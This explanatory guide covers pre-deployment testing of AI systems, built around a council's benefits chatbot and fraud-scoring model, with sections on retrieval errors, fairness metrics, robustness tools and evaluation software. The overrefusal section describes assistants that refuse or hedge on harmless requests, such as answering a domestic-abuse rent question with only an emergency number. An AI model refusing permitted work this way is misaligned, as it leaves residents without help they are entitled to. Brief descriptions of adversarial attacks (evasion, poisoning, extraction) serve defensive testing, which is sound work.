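# Testing AI Systems for Safety Before Deployment, and Choosing the Tools to Do It

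## What is tested before an AI system is deployed, and by whom

Before an organisation puts an AI system to use, pre-deployment testing examines whether the system does its job and what harm it could do. A bank tests a model before letting it score loan applicants, and a hospital tests software before letting it draft clinical notes. The usual methods of testing software work less well on AI systems. Many of these systems can give different answers to the same question, and when users can type whatever they like, testers cannot check every possible input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Outline* (2025) of a future standard on AI testing that many findings "will only be probabilistic and not provide certainty".

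Suppose a city council wants an assistant on its website to tell residents who qualifies for benefits, how much they can get, what the deadlines are and which documents they need. The council buys access to a language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies), adds its own instructions, connects the model to its guidance pages and expects 50,000 conversations a month. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the council, which does no training itself, is the deployer. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about national services in the UK, already uses such an arrangement. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

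### The model and the system around it

The model is only one part of the system a resident uses. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other usual parts: an input filter that screens the question, a system prompt that holds the deployer's standing instructions, a store of documents, and an output filter that screens the reply. Software searches the store for passages that match the question and passes them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system also includes the web page, the staff who keep the guidance current, and the phone line that takes over when the assistant cannot help.

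A system built on a sound model can easily fail. Suppose a model, on its own, correctly states the savings limit for a benefit. The council then connects it to a document store that holds both last year's page and this year's, and the search picks the old page. The assistant now gives the old limit, even though the model would have passed every test run on it alone.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed an earlier position, and gave models the superseded document. The old document turned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong. When the instructions told the model to follow the document, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. A council would write a similar instruction, because it wants answers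 from its own guidance and not from the model's memory. The models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. Adding the current page without deleting the old one only partly fixes the problem. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, accuracy fell by at least 20% when an old document appeared next to the current one.

Documents can also weaken a model's refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B had a 0.3% chance of giving an unsafe response on its own and a 7.9% chance when given harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found a less uniform pattern in five small open models. Documents on the same topic as a harmful question, but without the answer, clearly raised the rate of unsafe replies in only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. When one of the documents contained the answer, all five became less safe.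 Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with them, while the two safest models kept their places. A model's safety score without documents is therefore some guide to the safety of the full system, but a buyer who relied on that score alone could choose badly.

### What the terms mean

An evaluation is any defined procedure that measures some property of a model or system. Verification and validation are two kinds of evaluation. Verification checks the system against its written specification. If the council's contract requires a source link with every answer and a reply within ten seconds, verification establishes whether the supplier delivered that. Validation checks whether the system does what its users and setting need. An assistant could satisfy every clause of the contract and still fail residents, for instance because they describe their circumstances in words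 that the search software does not match to the official guidance. NIST points out that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case and of the organisation's own requirements. The deployer therefore has to do most of the validation. In British policing, the College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) requires each force to test machine-learning tools on its own data, however much testing they have already had.

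A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule. IMDA compares it to an exam with a question paper, an answer key and a grader, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the council's subject. It contains 22,066 questions and answers that a language model generated from the UK government's website, each with an imagined asker of a given age, education and region. The council could use it to compare candidate models on national benefits, but would need local questions to test answers about its own schemes. The answer key also goes out of date as policies change.

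Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. A red teamer reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt, whereas a benchmark stays the same whatever the system replies. Some attempts are attacks, and others are innocent but confusing questions that a tired or worried person might type.

A toolkit is a package of software, test items, checklists or guidance for assessing AI systems. Project Moonshot, for example, is free software from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that combines benchmarks, graders and red-teaming tools.

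Not everyone uses "testing" and "evaluation" in the same way. In the British public sector's shared framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, "testing" means checking the whole system and "evaluation" means assessing the model inside it. A supplier who reports a successful evaluation in that sense may never have run the complete product, so a buyer should ask exactly what the supplier ran.

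### Who does the testing

The developer tests the model during and after training, can change the model in response, and usually publishes some of the results. The deployer tests the system in its own setting, with its documents and users in mind.

Government institutes mostly test the models with the greatest potential for harm. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it runs evaluations so that governments understand capabilities that may pose risks. Its findings can be very important for national policy but of little use in judging whether a system answers a question about housing benefit correctly.

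Outside evaluators fill some of the gap. Some are firms that sell testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, because most earlier work had focused on models rather than finished applications. In one pairing, Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer-service chatbot with automatically generated prompts. Other evaluators are non-profits, such as the Open Data Institute in London, which helped create the benchmark of citizens' questions and released it for anyone to use.

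In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that deployers should test a system even if the developer has already done so, because the same weakness takes a different form in each setting. A general model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system with power to act may pay out the wrong refund. A model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once it is used with specialised data, filters, retrieval and multi-turn conversations. Singapore AISI therefore recommends that evaluators access the system the way users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, but without a connection to live services, so that a test cannot do damage.

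NIST observes that a developer knows its model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. The council's developer, for example, has never seen the council's document store, so it could not have tested the model with those documents, however careful it was.

The developer's results are still useful. IMDA treats them as evidence about how likely each risk is, but notes that further training the model for a special purpose can erode its safeguards. The council has neither the staff nor any good reason to repeat the developer's tests of properties that belong to the model itself, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon. But it must check everything that its own choices could have changed. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results for a system depend so heavily on its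 setting that they are hard to compare with anyone else's, so the council may not learn whether a neighbouring council's assistant is better.

### What could go wrong at the council

Majithia and colleagues warn that wrong or outdated answers to citizens can have severe consequences that probably nobody sees. For example, a resident who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a benefit has no reason to apply or complain, so the council has no rejected claim to review.

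The Open Data Institute found errors of this type when it compared models' answers with official guidance. One model gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died, and wrongly said that other benefits for the child would rule it out. Another told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it is not. Both were fairly small open models, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a current system given the right documents. But the mistakes show that someone who relied on a wrong answer could miss a payment they were entitled to, or count on one they could not get.

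In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to explain its rules to business owners. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), reporters tested it in 2024 and found that it gave answers saying that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but took the chatbot down in February 2026, after spending nearly $600,000 on its foundations alone.

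The council has other harms to consider. The assistant might reveal personal details that a resident typed in, or give worse answers to people who write in poor English. It might respond badly to someone who mentions suicide while asking about rent arrears. Pranksters will try to make it produce something offensive under the council's name.

At 50,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 1% means 500 bad conversations a month, and a rate of one in 10,000 still means five. The Government Digital Service most recently put the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat at 90%. At that rate, and with one question per conversation, about 5,000 of the council's answers each month would fall short, although many of GOV.UK Chat's shortfalls were answers that covered only part of a question. The council therefore needs to know both how many errors to expect and how many of them would cause someone to lose money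 or a home.

Several of the factors that IMDA uses to judge severity and likelihood apply here. The assistant is open to the public, accepts any question, serves people who may be old, ill or short of money, and produces more text than staff could read. The damage is limited because the assistant only gives information and cannot refuse a claim or stop a payment. If the assistant ever gained either power, the council would have to start its assessment again.

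### The order of work

IMDA's published procedure has three stages, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) has four. In practice, an organisation describes the intended use, lists possible harms, sets thresholds, tests the system, fixes problems, retests, decides whether to deploy, and monitors the system once it is deployed.

To describe the use, the council writes down who will ask questions, about which benefits and in which languages, and what the assistant must leave to staff. To list the harms, it can start with a standard catalogue and remove whatever does not apply, or start with its own sense of what would hurt residents most. IMDA considers the catalogue safer for high-stakes uses and the second approach quicker.

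The council should set its thresholds next, before it sees any results. IMDA's reason is that a team that has already seen its scores can change the thresholds to suit them. The council might decide that a single dangerous reply to a question about self-harm blocks the launch, and that the assistant must answer ordinary questions at least as accurately as the staff who answer the phones. It may revise a threshold later if it records a good reason.

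Then the testing starts. The evidence can come from several kinds of work:

- For a model that scores or sorts people, such as one that picks claims for fraud checks, testers compare its outputs with known outcomes, overall and for each group.
- Automated test suites put large numbers of prepared questions to a language model or a whole system and grade the replies.
- In adversarial testing, people or software try to make the system fail.
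- Replay runs records of earlier real use through the new system.
- Trials show what people do with the answers, and a pilot allows real use by a few people while staff watch closely and can stop it.
- Developers' published results and outside assessments can cover what the deployer is unable to measure for itself.

When the assistant fails a test, the council has to find out which part caused the failure. The search may have picked the wrong page, the system prompt may have been ambiguous, or a filter may have removed half the answer. Testers can examine each part separately, or switch one off and see what changes. IMDA recommends checking the parts even when the answers are right, because a model can answer correctly by luck after the search has fetched irrelevant documents, and may not do so next time. After a repair, the team reruns the old tests as well as the failed ones. *Evaluate*,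 from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, asks for more thorough retesting than ordinary software needs, because small changes can have large effects in an AI system. The agency also notes that a buyer may have to install a purchased system in its own environment before formal testing can begin, so the council should leave time for that in the contract.

A named official uses the test results to decide whether to deploy the assistant, restrict it or refuse it. If it is deployed, the council monitors it, because benefit rates change every year and residents ask questions that no tester thought of. The developer will also eventually replace the model with a newer one that the council hasn't tested, so staff need to run the saved questions again before they switch.

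## Testing models that score, sort or predict

Suppose the council also considers buying a model that picks out benefit claims for a fraud check. The model takes facts from a claim, such as the rent, the size of the household and recent changes of address, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. The council chooses a cut-off, and staff investigate every claim that scores above it. Banks use similar models to assess loan applications, and employers use them to sort job applicants.

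A scoring model is in one way easier to test than a chatbot, because its output is a number that testers can often compare with the known outcomes of the council's past claims. The hard parts are deciding which past claims to use and which errors matter most, and finding out whether the council's records of fraud are right.

### Past cases the model has not seen

A developer trains the model on past claims with known outcomes. If testers run it on the same claims, it may do well only because it has memorised them. The College of Policing therefore tells police forces to use test data that was not used in training. Developers usually hold out some of the records, perhaps a fifth, before training starts.

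Testers should also separate the training and test sets by time. Suppose a gang submits forty nearly identical false claims in one month. If the developer picks the held-out fifth at random, about 32 end up in the training data and eight in the test, and the model catches the eight because it was trained on near-copies of them. The next gang will use a different story, so this result overstates how well the model will do. Training on claims up to the end of 2024 and testing on claims from 2025 gives a more realistic estimate of its performance on future claims.

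Later information can also leak in through a single field. Suppose staff tick a "payment suspended" box when they open an investigation. A model trained on the finished records will learn that the box predicts fraud, but the box is always empty on the day a new claim arrives. Testers need to rebuild each record as it stood on the day of scoring. NIST lists the recommended split between training and test data among the things an organisation can document, so a buyer can reasonably ask a vendor for it. The vendor's held-out claims will probably come from other councils, though, so the buyer still needs a test on its own claims.

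### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A model that flags nothing is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A second model flags 80 of the fraudulent claims and 300 honest ones. It makes 320 mistakes, counting the 20 frauds it misses, so its accuracy is lower, at 96.8%, even though it catches most of the fraud.

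The College tells forces not to use accuracy for prediction tools, because it is unsuitable for rare events, especially when missing one could have severe consequences. It recommends precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 380, or 21%. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision, so the council has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to catch one more fraud.

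That depends on how much harm each error does. In the College's examples, a force should tolerate very few misses if a miss could leave someone at risk of death, but it can tolerate more false alarms if the only result is that one extra postcode gets leaflets about burglary. When the two harms can be measured in the same units, they also determine the cut-off. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and a claim has probability p of being fraudulent. Investigating the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M, so investigating is cheaper when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a false alarm costs £300 and a miss costs £2,700, the cut-off is 0.1. If the council decides that a wrongful investigation does as much harm as a miss, because it delays an honest family's rent money, the cut-off rises to 0.5.

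The calculation only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the claims that score 0.1 are fraudulent. Testers can check this by grouping claims with similar scores and counting the frauds in each group. Often the number of investigators, rather than the calculation, determines how many claims are reviewed. If staff can look at 200 claims a month, the useful measure is how many of the 200 highest-scoring claims are fraudulent.

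### Results for each group

A model can work well overall but poorly for some groups. In the College's bias audit, testers divide the test data into groups at risk of bias, run the model on each and compare the outcomes. The groups need not be minorities in the population. For example, a tool trained on domestic abuse records may work poorly on female perpetrators or male victims because the records contain few of either.

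Small groups also make the results uncertain. If the test data contain ten frauds from one group and the model catches eight, its true recall for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Splitting the data further, for example by age and sex together, leaves even fewer cases in each group.

Fairlearn, a free Python package, can compare a model's error rates across groups. Its documentation, which includes the *Installation and version guide*, covers common fairness measures, intersecting groups, confidence intervals and methods for reducing the gaps. Fairlearn's contributors run the project. They released version 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, a page in an index of Python software, and are developing 0.15.0. The main limit is that users must supply the true outcome of each case and the group each person belongs to before Fairlearn can compare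 error rates, and many councils do not record claimants' ethnicity.

### Three measures of fairness that conflict

Once testers have results for each group, they need a rule for calling them equal. Three rules are common:

- Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds requires it to catch the same share of the true cases in each group, and to wrongly flag the same share of everyone else.
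- Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in each group.

Suppose the council applies its fraud flag to two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A contains 200 true cases and group B contains 100. In both groups the model catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 160 | 80 |
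| Others wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 240 (24%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |

Equalised odds holds because both error rates are the same in groups A and B. Demographic parity fails because the model flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B, a ratio of 0.71. Predictive parity also fails, because two-thirds of the flags in group A are correct, compared with less than half in group B.

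The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of true cases in each group. In both groups, the model flags 80% of true cases and 10% of everyone else. Group A has a base rate of 20%, so for every 100 people the model flags 16 correctly and 8 wrongly. Group B has a base rate of 10%, so it flags 8 correctly and 9 wrongly. The higher base rate also raises the total share flagged, which is 24% in group A and 17% in group B.

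Better engineering cannot remove this conflict when base rates differ. A model can then satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only if it flags true cases and other people at the same rate, which is no better than picking people at random. A model that catches any fraud can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity only if it never raises a false alarm. The council could have both demographic parity and predictive parity, for example by flagging 170 people in each group, 80 of them correctly. But it would then catch 80% of the frauds in group B and only 40% of those in group A.

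Each repair also leaves somebody worse off. The council would have to flag 70 more people to bring group B up to 24%, and about 68 of them would be innocent if it chose them at random from those not yet flagged. Bringing group A down to 17% by dropping flags at random would let about 47 more frauds through. A better model might reach 67% precision in group B while still catching 80 frauds, but it could then make only 40 false alarms there, so an innocent person in group A would be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

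A toolkit can calculate all of these numbers, but the council has to decide which matters most, and that depends on how a flag affects people. If an investigation is itself a hardship, the council may care most that honest people in both groups are equally likely to be investigated. If staff treat a flag as evidence of guilt, the low precision in group B is the more serious problem.

The choice also depends on whether the council trusts its records. Group A may have twice as many recorded frauds only because staff used to investigate it more often. Equalised odds and predictive parity both rely on those records, so a biased model could pass either test. Demographic parity does not use them, but a model that reflects a real difference between the groups would fail it. Someone accountable has to make this judgement. In policing, the College says test results should go to an ethics oversight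 body before the force decides, and the chief constable must sign off any deployment.

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) calculates many such measures and includes methods for reducing bias. For the fraud flag, the "disparate impact", which is the ratio of the two flagging rates, would be 0.71, and the "average odds difference" would be zero. The average odds difference is the average of the gaps in recall and false alarms, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out and hide a failure of equalised odds.

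IBM created AIF360, and LF AI (2020), a branch of the Linux Foundation, announced that it was taking on the project along with two other IBM toolkits. piwheels' *aif360* dates the latest release, 0.6.1, to 8 April 2024, and ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* shows 210 open issues and no new code for more than a year. Fairlearn is the safer choice for a new project, unless the team needs a measure that only AIF360 has.

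Both packages also include methods meant to reduce a gap by changing the training data, the training itself or the scores afterwards. A deployer often cannot change the data or the training. The College warns that a force may have few options if it bought the tool ready-made and cannot see the code. The council could still set a different cut-off for each group, but treating people differently by group may be unlawful, so it would need legal advice first.

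### A hiring tool that passed on average

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a 2026 Stanford study of one vendor's hiring tool. The study covered 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as a sign of discrimination. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed this rule for their group. If the tool had advanced these applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

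The overall averages hid the problem. Suppose a tool advances 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% for finance jobs, while it advances 40% of white applicants for both. If each group splits evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool advances 40% of both groups overall and passes the audit. But for finance jobs alone, it advances Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, said this was roughly the pattern they found.

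These figures show that a vendor's overall pass under the four-fifths rule means little to an employer filling one position. US law treats each position separately, and Bana said that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. An employer should therefore ask for results by position, or calculate them from its own applicants. The rule tests demographic parity, so the figures do not show that the rejected applicants were as well suited to the jobs as those who advanced.

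The rule also needs care outside hiring, where being selected may be bad for the person. The fraud model fails at 0.71 if the council compares the shares of people flagged, but passes at 0.92 if it compares the shares not flagged, which are 76% and 83%.

### Wrong targets and repairs that do not last

Comparing groups will not reveal every problem, because a model can be good at predicting the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future spending as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected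 from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model could still have done well on a test that compared its scores with later spending. The council would make a similar mistake if it trained a model on claims that staff investigated when it wanted to find claims that were fraudulent.

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid such failures. Its Smart Check model used 15 data points to pick welfare applications for further investigation, according to the city's entry on overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website. The city found biased results in testing and revised the model, but some biases remained in a pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city scrapped the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city had consulted academics and welfare recipients, and that the model did no better than human case workers. Testers fit a correction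 to one sample, and new applicants may differ from it, so the council should repeat its group comparison on new claims after any correction.

Amsterdam checked its welfare fraud model for bias, but some other agencies did not check theirs. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias.

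### Changed and corrupted inputs

Real claims contain mistakes, such as a monthly rent entered in a box meant for weekly rent, or a field left empty. Testers can introduce such errors into held-out claims and count how many scores then cross the cut-off. If one mistyped digit often turns an ordinary claim into a suspected fraud, the council can add a check on the form or have staff confirm the figure before they act.

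Testers can use ready-made tools to degrade images and see how well a model still reads them. AI Verify, a free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, has packages that add blur, noise, rain, fog and snow at several levels of severity, according to the *aiverify-foundation* page on PyPI, Python's main package index. Testers then compare the model's performance on the original and degraded images.

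For tables of data, AI Verify uses a boundary attack. The attack starts from a record that the model classifies differently from the original, and moves it step by step towards the original without letting its classification change. The result is a record very close to the original that gets the opposite answer. Accuracy on such records measures how the model handles inputs chosen to defeat it, so it does not predict well how the model will handle typing errors. Some of the records may also be impossible, such as a household with 2.3 children.

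IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes four kinds of deliberate attack that its toolbox addresses. Evasion changes an input to get a different result, for example when a claimant learns which answers avoid a check. Poisoning tampers with the training data. Extraction copies a model by asking it many questions, and inference recovers private facts about the people in the training data. The toolbox works with tables, images, audio and video, and with all the popular machine-learning software, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18*.

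IBM gave this toolbox to the Linux Foundation too, but says its own team still leads development. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists the latest version as 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. The toolbox is itself a security risk. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical flaws in one component of versions up to 1.20.1. A team should run the toolbox on an isolated machine, and only with model files from a source the team trusts.

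### Explaining individual scores

Explanations of a model's decisions can help a claimant understand why the council is investigating her and help an investigator know where to look. They also help testers, who may find that the model relies heavily on something it should not, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The College recommends a simple test that needs no special software. The project team and the tool's future users run the tool and see whether they can predict and explain its decisions.

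SHAP is a Python package that divides a score among the inputs that produced it. According to its PyPI page, it uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. Suppose the average claim scores 10%, and one claim scores 40% because of a recent change of address and large cash deposits. The model would score this claim 15% given only the address change and 25% given only the deposits. The address change adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 10 points. The deposits add 15 points if they come first and 25 if second, so their share is 20. The two shares add up to the 30-point difference between this claim and the average.

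The shares depend on which comparison group defines the "average claim". When inputs are closely related, some methods run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high rent with no home. The shares describe only the model, so a large share for cash deposits does not mean that cash deposits cause fraud or that the score is right.

Volunteers actively maintain SHAP. Its *Release notes* date version 0.52.0 to 28 May 2026, and a candidate for the next release has followed. An update in March 2025 corrected wrong values that SHAP gave for some models when data were missing. Missing data are common in benefit claims, so testers should record which version they used.

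LIME creates many slightly altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the scores near the original. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. LIME can explain results for text, tables and images, according to Anaconda, another distributor of Python software. Because LIME picks the altered copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different reasons, so testers should repeat the run before relying on an explanation. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, hosts the code, but piwheels' *lime* page lists no release since 26 June 2020.

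AI Explainability 360, or AIX360, collects many explanation methods in one package, including SHAP and LIME. It also offers two measures of whether an explanation matches the model. "Faithfulness" checks whether removing the inputs that an explanation ranks as important changes the output most. For "monotonicity", testers add inputs back from least to most important and check whether each one improves the result.

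AIX360 was the third toolkit IBM handed to the Linux Foundation. Its latest version, 0.3.0, dates from 31 July 2023, according to Safety CLI, a software-security firm. It is also awkward to install, because the instructions in PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* require Python 3.6 for some methods, including SHAP, and Python 3.10 for others, including LIME. A team therefore cannot run SHAP and LIME in the same installation. A council that only wants SHAP would do better to install it by itself.

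### AI Verify

AI Verify combines most of these tests in one tool and produces a report. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, it explains models with SHAP and two other methods, measures robustness as described above, and compares groups on eight fairness measures. The eight measures form four pairs, and both measures in a pair show the same gap. For example, if recall is 10 points lower in one group, the share of missed cases is 10 points higher. The eight measures do not include demographic parity. In April 2025 the foundation added Veritas, a set of tests for financial firms.

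The toolkit comes with a checklist, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which sets out 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 on safety and six on fairness. Many of the checks require documents. One on transparency, for instance, requires evidence of an in-house policy on communicating with consumers. A completed checklist can therefore show that an organisation has the right policies without showing much about how well its model works.

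The foundation still maintains the toolkit. piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine* dates version 2.1.0 of the test engine to 28 August 2025, and depscope.dev lists a later version, 2.2.1. The toolkit's most serious limit for a buyer is that it needs the model as a file. A council that has its claims scored by a vendor's online service doesn't have that file, so it would have to ask the vendor to run AI Verify, or put the scores, outcomes and groups into Fairlearn itself. The technical tests also cover only models that work on tables or images. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs users to Project Moonshot for applications built on language models.

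## Automated test suites for language models

The council's benefits assistant, unlike the fraud model, returns paragraphs of text, and two correct replies to the same question may share few words. An automated test suite can still grade thousands of replies overnight and do so again after every change to the system. Using human testers for this would cost far too much.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives shared advice on running such tests. NAAIMES is a group of government institutes, and its ten members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task. It does not cover tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the procedure for those is much the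 same.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and of how severe that harm would be. Harm can arise when a user wants something harmful, or when the model gives a wrong answer to an innocent question, such as the right dose of a drug. Most of the council's risks come from innocent questions.

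### The steps of a test run

Testers begin by writing down exactly what they want to measure. "Gives safe answers" is too vague to grade, but "states the right savings limit for the benefit the resident describes" is clear enough. They then collect test items, each with a question and whatever the grader will need, such as the correct figure or a list of points a good reply must cover.

Suppose the council collects 1,000 questions. Staff will use some to improve the system prompt and the document search, and must hold others back for the final result, as with the fraud model. NAAIMES calls reporting results on the same items used for tuning "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests starting with two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20 to 30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. The council sets aside 300 questions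 for that test.

Temperature, one of the model's settings, controls how random its choice of words is. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. The same model can also perform differently across providers, since some run compressed versions to save money. The council should therefore test with the provider and settings that residents will get. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, similarly advises against testing through a programming interface when the risk lies in a consumer chatbot.

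Because replies vary, testers ask each question several times. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply to one message about self-harm 10% of the time. A single attempt has a 10% chance of finding the problem, while ten attempts have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Testers also have to choose how to combine the results. If nine replies are safe and one is dangerous, the average score is 90%, a majority vote passes the item, and a worst-case rule fails it. The council has decided that one dangerous reply about self-harm blocks the launch, so it needs the worst-case rule for those questions and can use an average for ordinary ones.

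A grader that follows a fixed rule can check whether a reply to a suicidal resident contains the right helpline number, but it cannot judge the rest of the reply. A language model can, if the testers give it a rubric, a written list of what counts as a pass. Anthropic recommends breaking the rubric into separate pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the reply named the right benefit and whether it gave the right deadline. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one under test, because otherwise a model may be grading itself or a closely related model.

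NAAIMES warns that automatic grading pushes testers towards whatever a machine can easily score. For example, the council could quickly count how many replies link to the official guidance, but still not know whether a worried resident could follow those replies.

A test result should come with a margin of error. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says contributors to the institute's public test collection should report at least the accuracy and its standard error for pass-or-fail tests. If a model answers 270 of 300 questions correctly, its accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so its accuracy on similar questions is probably between about 87% and 93%.

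Finally, the testers keep a log of every question, reply and grading decision, along with the model version, the provider and the prompts. Suppose the document search crashes during the run and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" 300 times. A grader that looks for harmful content will pass every reply, and the summary will show a perfect score. Anyone who reads the log will see the problem. A small trial run would have caught it earlier and for less money.

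### Harmful answers and needless refusals

An assistant that has crashed or refuses every request can pass a safety test because it never gives a harmful answer. It is also useless to residents, and some of them would lose money as a result. Anthropic therefore wants evaluations to count both harmful compliance and "overrefusal", where the model refuses or hedges on a request it should have answered.

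The best items for testing whether an assistant refuses the right requests come in pairs on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. The assistant should refuse "How do I hide my partner's income from the council?" but fully answer "Do I have to declare my partner's income if he has just moved out?" It should also fully answer "My husband hits me. Can I get help with rent if I leave?", but an overcautious assistant might react to the violence and give only an emergency number.

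On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that scores models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type. It averages the two results, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with making weapons.

Any such average can hide a difference that matters to a deployer. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count double. Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. Both score 96. If 1,000 residents a month ask sensitive but harmless questions, A turns away 100 of them and B turns away 20. The council should compare the two rates separately and decide how many extra refusals of harmless questions it will accept to prevent one harmful answer. For now, the index also leaves out bias and data privacy,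 two of the council's main concerns, because the right response depends on judgement or context.

### The main tools

Some tools are software for running tests, and others are mainly published results that a buyer can look up.

Inspect is free software from UK AISI for setting up repeatable tests, scoring them and keeping detailed logs. A companion project, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that over 240 people have contributed to Inspect since its release in May 2024. The playbook itself is a guide to the computing setup that large evaluations need. Inspect can test a model over the internet, so the council would not need the model's files. To test the complete assistant, someone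 would have to write code that connects Inspect to it. The ready-made evaluations mostly cover subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge, so the council would use Inspect mainly to run its own questions.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is free software that runs academic benchmarks on bare models in a standard way. Many of its multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Testers can get these probabilities from a model running on their own computers, but many commercial services do not return them. The harness is therefore more useful to a developer comparing versions of an open model than to a council renting access to a closed one.

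Project Moonshot can test a model or a finished application, as long as the tester can connect to it, but setting it up takes some technical skill. *Open-source Safety Testing Benchmarks and Tools*, a February 2025 survey by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, singled out Moonshot's test sets for Singapore, which include one that swaps in local slang. A British council would have to write the equivalent for its own residents. In July 2026, NAAIMES still named Moonshot, together with Inspect, as an example of software that reduces the risk of testers introducing their own errors.

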